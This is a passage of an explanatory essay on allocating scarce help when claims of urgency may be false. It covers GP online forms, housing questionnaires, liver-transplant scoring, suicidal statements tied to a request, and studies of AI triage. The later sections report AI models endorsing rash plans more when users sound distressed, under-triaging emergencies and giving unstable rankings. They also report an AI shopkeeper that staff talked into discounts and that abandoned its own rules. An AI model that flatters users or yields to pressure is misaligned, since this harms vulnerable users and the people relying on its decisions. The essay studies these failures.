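Such a response can also teach people to understate. Commenting on an article in the doctors' magazine Pulse, whose site allows only GPs to comment, one reader said patients had learned that an online form tells them to call an ambulance if they enter a pain score of 7 or more. The reader said they therefore enter 6 and continue to the next question. This is another anecdote, and a sarcastic one, but if the practice is common, a score of 6 on that form can mean anything from moderate pain to agony.

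Other patients report serious symptoms where nobody expects them. From 1 October 2025, English practices had to accept online requests from 8am to 6.30pm. Pulse's *Patients reporting life-threatening conditions through online tools, GPs warn* surveyed 431 GPs and practice managers that month, and 67% were worried about safety. One GP described a man who couldn't breathe but used a form for non-urgent conditions, and someone who mentioned on a change-of-address form that they had been vomiting blood all weekend. A practice might not have read either form for hours. None of these patients was trying to jump a queue, but these are also clinicians' anecdotes, and the survey can't show how often such things happen.

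The government replied that patients should phone or come in if a problem is urgent. That advice helps only patients who know that their problem is urgent. NHS England said that satisfaction was higher in practices already offering the service, but the blogger's figures contradict this. The doctors' union, the BMA, has been in dispute with the government since the change began.

There is firmer evidence that forms can miss important information. HSSIB's *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* (2024), from England's health safety investigators, found that the tools did not always collect the information that practices needed. Pulse reported that the investigation linked the tools to harm and death in a small number of cases. In one case, which involved no lying or exaggeration, a patient had a history of skin cancer, but a second request form didn't flag it. The practice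 treated the request as routine, which delayed the diagnosis.

*How patients experienced an online GP consultation system* (Moschogianis, Darley and colleagues, 2024) reports that most patients preferred the online form to older ways of contacting their GP, and some found it easier to raise sensitive subjects online. A minority worried that they were now responsible for including the right details, and that a doctor who couldn't see them would miss something.

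Doctors have little time to look for what is missing from a request. For *Choreographing Triage* (2026), Brenman, Spitters and colleagues spent about 600 hours observing three English practices. In one, the triage doctor's inbox could receive more than 300 requests in a day. They found that requests moved faster through digital systems, but patients could have less influence over the kind of appointment they got.

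Some evidence suggests that online triage does not overload hospitals. The Health Foundation's *How are total triage and remote consultation changing the use of emergency* (2020) compared 19 practices that adopted one supplier's system early with 133 that adopted it later. In 2019 the early adopters' patients made about 3% fewer A&E visits, with no detectable difference in emergency admissions.

Staff in the surveyed practices had to open dozens of forms to find the urgent one. An assistant can read every message at once, check them all for danger signs, including those that users have labelled as routine, and ask a follow-up question immediately.

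### Ranking people for housing

American homelessness services have far fewer subsidised homes than people who need them. During the 2010s, many ranked applicants with a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). Its questions, mostly yes-or-no, cover health, drug use, violence and time spent homeless, and the answers add up to a score. On the second version for single adults, a score of 8 or more out of 17 suggested permanent housing with support.

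Anyone who understands the scoring has a reason to exaggerate by answering yes. But many of the questions ask people to admit to a stranger that they use drugs, have sold sex or have a mental illness, and a parent may fear losing a child by answering truthfully. People who don't trust the interviewer therefore have a reason to conceal their needs, so nobody can tell from a low score alone whether someone has little need or was afraid to answer truthfully.

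In a Midwestern community, Molly Brown and colleagues found that people's VI-SPDAT scores were not very consistent when they took the questionnaire again, and did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness services (*Reliability and validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool*, 2018). *Coordinated Entry Systems*, a 2019 analysis by the consultancy C4 Innovations, found that people of colour received lower scores on average than White people in the communities it studied. OrgCode, one of the organisations that created the questionnaire, later began phasing it out.

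In 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stopped ranking most applicants by their own answers. The replacement method, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, uses existing county records to estimate a person's chances of a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking and frequent emergency department visits if they stay homeless for another year. It combines these estimates into a score from 1 to 10. Most applicants can no longer gain by exaggerating or lose by being too embarrassed to answer. Research by the assessment's developers found that it was more accurate than the questionnaire at identifying people who went on to have these outcomes.

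But records show contact with services, which is an imperfect guide to need. Someone who avoids hospitals for fear of the bill looks healthier on record than someone who goes every week. Jail bookings depend partly on where the police patrol. A woman who left a violent partner yesterday may have no record of it, and the county still needs a fallback questionnaire for newcomers and others with little data. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (Tzu-Sheng Kuo, Hong Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports concerns about such choices of data and aims from interviews with county workers, service providers and unhoused people.

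The people most likely to end up in hospital or jail aren't necessarily those whom a home would help most, which also raises the question of whom triage should prioritize. Neither the questionnaire nor the records directly measure how much a home would help someone. The same difficulty arises when researchers ask language models to rank homeless households.

### Two rules that people learned to work around

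Liver transplants in the United States show how a rule can change the way doctors treat patients. Before March 2002, a patient with chronic liver disease could move up the waiting list by being in intensive care. Each transplant centre decided which of its own patients went into intensive care, and centres in the same area competed for the same livers.

In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), the economist Jason Snyder studied what happened when intensive care stopped affecting a patient's place on the liver transplant waiting list. Use of intensive care fell most sharply in areas with several competing centres, and Snyder found no evidence that changes in patients' health explained the fall. Apparently some centres had been putting patients in intensive care to get them a liver sooner. The expense of an intensive care bed didn't deter centres with enough to gain, and it made the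 claim of urgency look more convincing than it was.

The new rule used a score called MELD, based on three blood tests:

3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin rises when the liver fails to clear waste, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5 has a liver-transplant priority (MELD) score of about 23. A doctor can't raise that score by moving the patient to another ward.

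The score still relied on doctors to report dialysis truthfully. It counted patients on regular dialysis as having a creatinine of 4, whatever their blood test showed, which would raise this patient's score from 23 to about 33. In the years after 2012, investigators in Germany, which used the same score, found that doctors at some centres had reported dialysis that had not taken place.

Measurement can also be unfair when nobody cheats. The MELD score, which ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant, uses creatinine to measure kidney problems. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore produce less creatinine, so the score underestimated their kidney problems. The United States added points for women in 2023, two decades after it adopted the score.

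In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover traced how officials manipulated the Colombian poverty score mentioned earlier. At first, some local politicians timed the household interviews around elections. Then, in the late 1990s, local officials received the scoring formula, and a suspicious number of families began to score just below the cut-off, which was 47 out of 100 in towns. The excess was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

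Camacho and Conover could detect this without knowing any family's true income. Poverty varies smoothly across a population, so there should be about as many families at 46 as at 48, and a sudden drop at the cut-off means somebody has been adjusting answers. A health service could look for the same pattern in its online forms. If pain scores of 6 are far more common than scores of 5 and 7, patients have probably learned the lowest score that triggers the ambulance instruction.

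A sharp cut-off encourages this behaviour because one point can decide whether a family gets everything or nothing. If help rises gradually with the score, each false point brings less extra help. Cash can be given out this way, but a liver or a flat can go to only one recipient.

### Suicidal statements tied to a request

Sometimes a patient tells hospital staff that they will kill themselves unless they get something, such as admission, medication or somewhere to sleep. Clinicians call this *contingent* suicidality.

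A sound approach is for staff to respond to every such statement by asking calmly and directly about suicidal thoughts, intentions and past attempts, working out with the person how to stay safe, and arranging follow-up. They then decide about the bed or the medication as they would for any other patient, taking into account what the assessment showed. Patients don't have to prove that the statement is sincere to get care, and making it doesn't automatically get them what they requested. Nurses treat a pain rating of 10 in much the same way.

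There is a little follow-up evidence on people who make such statements. Michael Lambert's *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality* (2002) followed 137 patients and reported no suicides among those whose threats had been contingent, while some of the others had died by suicide. This suggests the distinction is informative, but it is a poor basis for ignoring anyone. A group of 50 people with no deaths, for example, could still have a true risk as high as about 6%. Clinicians had also assessed these patients in person, so they knew much more than an assistant that sees only the word "unless".

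In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. Services can avoid relying on such predictions by offering support to everyone who says they are suicidal.

Safety plans and follow-up calls seem to help suicidal patients. Barbara Stanley and colleagues reported in 2018 on 1,640 suicidal patients at emergency departments for American veterans. Some hospitals offered a written safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and others gave their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of patients at the hospitals offering plans and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at the others. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But a plan and a few calls take little time, so giving them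 to someone who falsely claims to be suicidal is a much smaller mistake than withholding them from someone who is at risk.

The two decisions can't always be completely separate. If a man says he will kill himself unless he gets a shelter bed, the assessment may show that another night outside would put him in danger. Staff then have a reason to find him a bed, because it would reduce that danger. They would have the same reason if he had described his situation without making a threat.

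If a job applicant threatens suicide should the application fail, an assistant can ask about the applicant's safety, offer a crisis line and keep helping with the application as well as it usually would. Stopping would punish the applicant for speaking up, and putting in extra effort because of the threat would reward anyone who learned to make the same threat.

This approach stops working when the safety response itself is scarce, such as an hour with a counsellor. If a service has ten counsellors free and a hundred people say they are suicidal, it can't give each of them an hour tonight. It can still give everyone a short first conversation to decide who sees a counsellor first, but then it has to judge who is in most danger partly on their word.

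## Tests of AI models given claims of urgency and distress

Agencies are increasingly considering using language models to decide who should get scarce help first. Researchers have tested how models rank people by need and how they respond to distress and claims of urgency. Nearly all of these tests treat what the claimant says as true, so they show how a model weighs honest claims but not whether it can recognise false ones. A model that handles honest claims badly is unlikely to do better when some claimants lie.

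### Ranking homeless households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Each household had answered a version of the VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire that many American services used to rank applicants. The researchers gave a model the answers of two households at a time and had it choose which should get transitional housing, the scarcer and more intensive kind of help. They did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, combined the choices into a ranking, and then repeated the process.

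The table shows how closely each model's two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Agreement was so low that a family's place in the queue depended mostly on which run it was in. The rankings were also almost unrelated to the questionnaire's scores. That is only weak evidence against the models, since the questionnaire was itself unreliable, but the models were no better than the questionnaire at predicting whom caseworkers housed. Given two single adults, only one of whom got housing, the questionnaire score identified the one who was housed about 69% of the time, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. For families and young people, every method was close to chance.

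In one of Llama's rankings of young people, the five most influential answers were all blanks, on subjects such as abusive relationships and running away from home. Three moved a person's rank in one direction and two in the other. People leave such questions blank because they are ashamed or don't trust the interviewer, so a model with no consistent way of handling blanks will rank these people arbitrarily.

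Pokharel and colleagues also gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of household profiles that earlier researchers had shown to members of the public. In one version the models saw only a forecast of how likely each household was to become homeless again. Seven of the eight consistently gave the better housing to the household with the lower risk, although American services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first. Either choice is defensible, because a household with good prospects may benefit more from a home. But if honest answers raise a household's forecast risk, they would reduce its chances of getting the better housing from these seven models, and claimants who worked this out would start to hide their problems. An agency therefore has to tell the model whether to favor the most vulnerable households or those likely to benefit most.

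### Three people in a circle

When a model compares people two at a time, its judgments can also contradict each other within a single run. Suppose a shelter has one bed, and the model judges that Ivo needs it more than Mei, Mei more than Ruth, and Ruth more than Ivo. No ranking fits all three judgments. If the shelter compares Ivo with Mei first and then compares the winner with Ruth, Ruth gets the bed. If it starts with Mei and Ruth, Ivo gets it, and if it starts with Ruth and Ivo, Mei does. The bed goes to whoever was left out of the first comparison, so the order of the comparisons decides who gets it.

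In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), the same research group counted these circles. A judge who chose at random would produce circles in 25% of trios, because the three choices can come out in eight equally likely ways and two of them form a circle. Statisticians convert the share of circular trios, r, into a *coefficient of consistency*, which is about 1 − 4r for large groups. It is 0 for the random judge and 1 for a judge whose choices never form a circle.

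The researchers reused the St. Louis households and added 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, each described by vital signs, medication, main complaint and pain score. To keep the data confidential, they tested three small models that they could run on their own computers. The table converts their coefficients into percentages. "Reversed" is the share of pairs that came out in opposite orders in two runs. Random rankings would give 50%.

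| Model | Families: circular trios | Families: reversed pairs | Emergency patients: circular trios | Emergency patients: reversed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.3% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 4.6% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Llama's comparisons contradicted one another least in all four groups of people studied. Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run, though its lead was negligible for emergency patients. The two measures can differ because combining many comparisons averages out contradictions. A model could also avoid contradictions by following a new random order in each run, but its rankings would be worthless.

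These results are far better than those from 2025, when the same Llama model ranked the same households. The two papers measure agreement differently, but that can't explain a gap this large. The new prompt is the most likely cause. The old prompt asked which household should get transitional housing, while the new one asked which was more vulnerable, defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing services again within two years despite getting help, and allowed ties. It also asked for a short explanation, which Pokharel and colleagues found improved consistency. An agency that tried a model with one hastily written prompt could easily reject a usable model, or trust a prompt that works only for the cases the agency tried.

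A consistent ranking can still be unfair or easy to cheat. The researchers acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. A model that always put the person with the most dramatic story first would pass both tests. Consistency may even make lying more worthwhile. Dana gains little from inventing an eviction when the ranking is mostly random, but if certain answers reliably raise her rank, she can find out which ones.

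All of these models were small, and none was recent by late 2026. Current frontier models may well rank people more consistently. The results are still relevant, though, because a housing agency that can't send confidential records to an outside company may have to run a small model itself.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Its functions include advising users how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it two to four days later, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

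The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and the other with measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, and by adding or leaving out a friend's opinion and an obstacle such as lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses. For half the cases, three doctors had agreed on a single right answer.

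| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

The last figure, which drew a lot of attention, comes from 64 responses about just two conditions, so it doesn't mean that the service missed half of all emergencies. The service under-triaged an asthma attack 28 times out of 32, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, 5 times out of 32. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta), it got all 128 responses right. A reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* remarked in the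 published peer reviews that the 16 variants had so little effect that the service wasn't really tested 960 times.

The service seems to have handled emergencies that were still developing poorly. In the asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of respiratory failure, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis case, it sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times when given symptoms alone, but only 11 times out of 16 when also given blood results. The Emergency Severity Index guards against this mistake by not letting normal vital signs lower a patient's urgency level.

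A rule like that has a drawback, because measurements also keep a service from sending everyone to the doctor. For minor problems, they reduced the share of overly cautious responses from 95% to 34%. An assistant could let normal results lower the priority of a sore throat but ignore them when the symptoms suggest something that can worsen within hours.

### A friend's opinion and a missing crisis line

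In half the variants, the patient passed on somebody else's view, something close to cheap talk, which was either falsely reassuring ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or falsely alarming. Where doctors had accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, these remarks raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. After adjusting for differences between cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 11.7, with a wide margin of error (3.7 to 36.6).

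This figure covers changes in both directions, after false alarms as well as false reassurance. Their summary mentions it only in connection with friends and family who play symptoms down, which makes it sound as if reassurance made unsafe advice nearly twelve times as likely. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. Thirty of the 32 changes that followed a friend's remark stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable. In cases with one right answer, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage. So hearsay had some influence on the service's advice when the right level of care was already uncertain, as it might with a human listener. Patients could exploit this a little to get an earlier appointment, or be worse off because a spouse dismissed their symptoms.

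Mentioning money, transport or work made no detectable difference to the advice. Neither did the patient's race or sex, although the test was too small to rule out a difference that matters. The under-triage rate for Black patients could have been anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than for White patients to 14 points higher.

The findings on suicidal thoughts are more worrying. ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to a crisis line in 41 of 224 responses across seven scenarios, with little relation to how serious the situation was. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone is suicidal. The service had no reason to ration the link, because links aren't scarce and showing one to someone who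 didn't need it would have done almost no harm.

Sending cases to a human when the model is unsure is a useful safeguard only if the model reports lower confidence when it is wrong. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' reply to reviewers, average confidence was 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once they allowed for how hard each case was. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern with messages about mental health. The chatbots gave high confidence ratings in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency, so a nurse who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would have seen none of the 23.

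### How much the answer format matters

In their prompt, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. One of the three reviewers had objected to the forced choice, and the researchers added it to the paper's limitations. They argued that real users, whose accounts are less complete, would probably fare no better.

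Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of the error came from the format. Their first study used 17 scenarios of their own and five newer models. In their asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 6 attempts with letters and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but both did so in all 25 when answering freely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 got every attempt right in both formats. An early version of the paper reported only this first study, which made it look as if the exam format had caused the failures.

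The later version complicates this. The researchers ran the original 60 cases, without the variants, through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the two Claude models and the two Gemini models. They also had the cases rewritten as a patient might put them, and a doctor checked that this hadn't changed the facts or the urgency.

| Wording and answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
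| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's style, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free answers scored slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies. But every free answer counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24–48 hours". Many free answers also told the patient to check something and go to the emergency department if it got worse. That may be sensible advice for someone at home, and a chatbot would normally wait for the reply. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the more difficult answers rated 20 safe.

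So the retest doesn't support the claim that chatbots miss half of emergencies, or the claim that they do fine once they can talk normally. It also doesn't show how good ChatGPT Health was, because the service wasn't available where the researchers worked. In the original data, ChatGPT Health got one of the four emergency cases wrong when the case didn't include a friend's opinion or an obstacle, but four answers are too few to say much.

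If an assistant hands out appointments, advice such as "Be seen today, and go straight to hospital if you can't finish a sentence" doesn't give the patient a place in the queue, so a person or program has to turn it into a priority. When two AI models did this for the patient-style free answers, they disagreed on 11.5% of them. It would probably be better to let the assistant talk and ask questions first, then make it choose a priority level that staff can check.

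Other people's opinions, relayed by the patient, can still influence some newer models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 16 times, and its answers varied particularly when the patient mentioned somebody else's view.

The order in which a claimant mentions things may also matter. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models doing triage step by step stick to the patient's main complaint and don't make proper use of the other evidence. If deployed assistants do the same, people could exaggerate more effectively by opening with a symptom such as chest pain, and someone who asks to change their address before mentioning that they are vomiting blood would be in danger.

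None of these tests covers the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT now uses, so the error rates reported here are out of date. But an agency can cheaply repeat the tests on whatever model it plans to use.

### When the user is upset

An assistant may also change its answer because of how a user feels, even when the facts stay the same. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models with simulated users about to make a rash decision. One wanted to quit an office job to write full time. This user had about 500 followers, earned $75 a month from writing and had six months of savings. The others wanted either to borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop or to emigrate without a firm plan.

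Each user told the story in one of three ways: in a single message, over several messages without emotion, or over several messages with the same facts plus burnout, loneliness and desperation. The user then announced the decision, asked the model to agree, and pressed it to say everything would be fine. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they encouraged the plan.

Spreading the facts over several messages raised the average score from 12.2 to 18.6, which could be chance. Adding distress raised it to 31.5, which almost certainly wasn't. The models differed a good deal:

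| Model | Several messages, no emotion | Several messages, with distress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |

The change for Claude Opus 4.8 was small enough to be chance, but the other five increases were statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most expensive models in the test, changed the most, so paying more didn't protect users. The researchers first thought the top OpenAI and Google models were unaffected, but then found that technical faults had cut off many of those models' replies.

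Part of the increase may be ordinary kindness, since one of the eight items in the score was a supportive tone, and a gentle reply can still contain a clear warning. But that item could add at most 12.5 points, and only if every reply went from no support to the maximum, so tone alone is very unlikely to explain an average rise of 12.9. Two human coders ranked the replies in roughly the same order as the AI judge but scored them about 24 points higher, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

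Shin and colleagues cite a study in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed emotion. That study tested factual questions rather than decisions about money or work, but the two results are consistent.

The models in these tests agreed more with distressed users, which isn't the same as helping them more. If an assistant that rations help behaved similarly, Dana could get a refund or an early appointment by sounding desperate. Sincere users would also be harmed. Someone who is burnt out and about to give up a salary needs the warning more than a calm user does, but five of the six models weakened it. Claude Opus 4.8 responded to signs of vulnerability with more caution, and in this case taking someone's feelings seriously does mean being less willing to do what they ask.

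One possible remedy is to have one model listen and respond with sympathy, then pass a list of facts to a second model, which would decide without reading the conversation. In Shin and colleagues' scenarios, the second model would get the same list for a calm user and a distressed one, so emotion couldn't change its decision. But despair is sometimes the most important fact, so the list would need an entry for it, such as "says they don't think they can hold on". A dishonest user can get that entry onto the list too, because separating the models doesn't verify what users say.

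### An experiment with false claims and scarce places

None of the studies above varied both whether a claim of urgency was true and how much help was available. An agency can learn little from them about what would happen if it put a model in charge of ten appointments and users knew it. A suitable experiment could follow the example of the hundred users fairly closely.

Researchers would give each participant a private card describing a situation, which would be urgent for 10% of participants and routine for the rest. A place would pay $10 to someone with an urgent card and $1 to someone with a routine card. Participants would then ask the model for a place in their own words, and could lie. The study would use people because lies written by a language model may share quirks of style that another model can detect. The researchers would also ask some participants with urgent cards to play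 their problem down, as embarrassed or stoical patients do.

Suppose a model has ten places to give to 100 users, of whom ten have urgent needs and 90 have routine ones. Seven of the urgent users say their need is urgent, and three play it down. Of the routine users, 30 claim urgency and 60 admit they can wait. The model draws lots among the users it classifies as urgent. The table shows what several kinds of model would achieve on average.

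| What the model does | Outspoken urgent users helped (of 7) | Quiet urgent users helped (of 3) | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores what people say and draws lots among all 100 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 19 |
| Believes every claim | 1.9 | 0 | 27 |
| Rejects 20 of the 30 false claims and 2 of the 7 true ones | 3.3 | 0 | 40 |
| Does the same, but also recognises the 3 quiet users | 2.8 | 1.7 | 50 |
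| Recognises everyone's true state | 7 | 3 | 100 |

A single accuracy score would hide most of this. The third model detects lies fairly well, but it turns away two in seven honest people before the draw. Finding the three quiet users adds as much as 10 to the total, so a developer who worked only on catching liars would miss a good part of the possible gain.

The researchers would then give the model the same conversations with 10, 40 or 100 places to hand out, and have it rate each person's urgency as well as choose who gets a place. The ratings should stay the same, because a shortage of places doesn't make anyone's need less urgent. If the ratings fall when places are scarce, the model is making the mistake that the Emergency Nurses Association warns nurses against.

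They would also compare how often people with the same routine card get a place when they exaggerate and when they tell the truth. The difference measures how much lying helps. They should measure it again after participants have played several rounds and seen which stories work, since a model that catches beginners may fail against people with practice. In some rounds the model should be able to ask follow-up questions or check one fact in five, to test whether either reduces the advantage of lying and how many honest people fail the check.

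The number of different cases matters more than the number of responses. Researchers would need roughly 400 independent conversations with each model to reliably distinguish one that believes 50% of honest claims from one that believes 60%, and 16 versions of the same asthma attack would not count as 16 independent conversations. The participants should also include people who write in a second language, people who write very little and people who describe pain without drama, because a model may disbelieve some of these groups more than others even if it does well on average.

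Telling participants on a card that they are desperate can't make them feel that way. To test a model on real feelings, researchers could work with a counselling service whose clinicians already assess everyone who gets in touch. With the callers' consent, the model would read their first messages and rank them, and the researchers would compare its ranking with the clinicians' later judgment. The model's ranking wouldn't affect anyone's care, so hardly any callers would have a reason to lie to it. The comparison would therefore show how often the model overlooks real despair, but not how well it handles feigned despair.

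## What assistants in public use show

People who use a real assistant can learn how it reacts to what they tell it and change what they say. Most tests of AI models can't show this because researchers write the messages in advance. ChatGPT users had a reason to adjust their messages in September 2025, when OpenAI began changing which model answered people who seemed distressed.

### Moving distressed users to another model

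OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model. In the company's tests, reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

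By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router worked message by message and that any switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who mentioned a bereavement could get one answer from a different model and the next from the usual one. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Turley was responding to "strong reactions" about GPT-4o, an older model that many subscribers liked for its warmth. They objected to losing the model mid-conversation, without any say, when they were upset.

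Suppose one of these users, Lena, values an answer from GPT-4o at 5 and an answer from the replacement at 3. She gains 2 by writing "it's been a long week" instead of "I can't go on", as long as the milder words don't trigger the switch. She is then like the stoics in Crawford and Sobel's model, whose "I'm fine" could mean almost anything. Because the switch happens message by message, she can also easily find what triggers it. She can notice a change of tone, ask which model is active, rephrase and try again, much as patients reportedly learned to enter a pain score of 6.

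At first, users who had used up their access to a reasoning model also had a small reason to feign distress, since it could get them one. That reason disappeared within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from 3 October the router sent messages showing distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI had found that Instant now handled such messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and answered faster. Anyone could use Instant without feigning distress, but the router still switched Lena away from GPT-4o.

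Teenagers may have a much stronger reason to hide distress than the loss of a favourite model. In the September announcement, OpenAI also promised to notify parents with linked accounts when its system detected that their child was in acute distress. The company planned to have experts guide the feature so that it supported trust between parents and teenagers, but a teenager who fears a parent's reaction may still tell ChatGPT less.

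### Better answers for the people it can detect

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave results for the updated model at the end of October. The decreases in the table are relative to the version of GPT-5 released in August. "Undesired" means that a response did not fully comply with the company's guidelines.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Compliant on difficult test cases, before and after |
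| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If their ratings were right, Lena's softer wording kept her with GPT-4o, which was more likely to answer her badly.

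These figures measure how well the new model answers, but provide little evidence about whether the switching made people hide their feelings. The count misses users who learn to sound calm. If a fifth of those with signs of suicidal planning learned to do this, the share in the table would fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, and fewer people would appear to be in danger.

Detection has a second problem, which OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people in danger and 9,985 others, so nearly nine in ten flags are mistakes. These mistakes hardly matter if a flag leads only to a careful reply from a model people like just as much. If it switches people to a model they dislike, almost 10,000 who were in no danger also learn to avoid talking about their feelings.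 If it led to an hour with a counsellor, most of the counsellors' time would go to people who were not in danger.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, together with GPT-5 Instant, the model it had been sending distressed users to. Its release notes up to August 2026 list no further change to the routing. Users like Lena no longer have GPT-4o to lose, so their original reason for hiding distress has weakened, although some may have a new favourite model. Training every model to respond well to distress would remove the incentive more reliably, because users who reported distress honestly would then get a different answer from the same model.

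### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic ran a small, playful trial of an AI allocator in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, which it described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a fridge of snacks and other goods under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with staff over Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff didn't have to prove anything to get a better deal. Anthropic reports that they talked Claudius into providing many discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

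Claudius also didn't keep to its own rules. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Customers who had believed the announcement would have paid full price while more persistent colleagues got discounts.

Claudius also missed a much better signal. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15. Unlike a plea for a discount, this offer would have cost the customer money, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

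Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic also gave it better tools and a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half.

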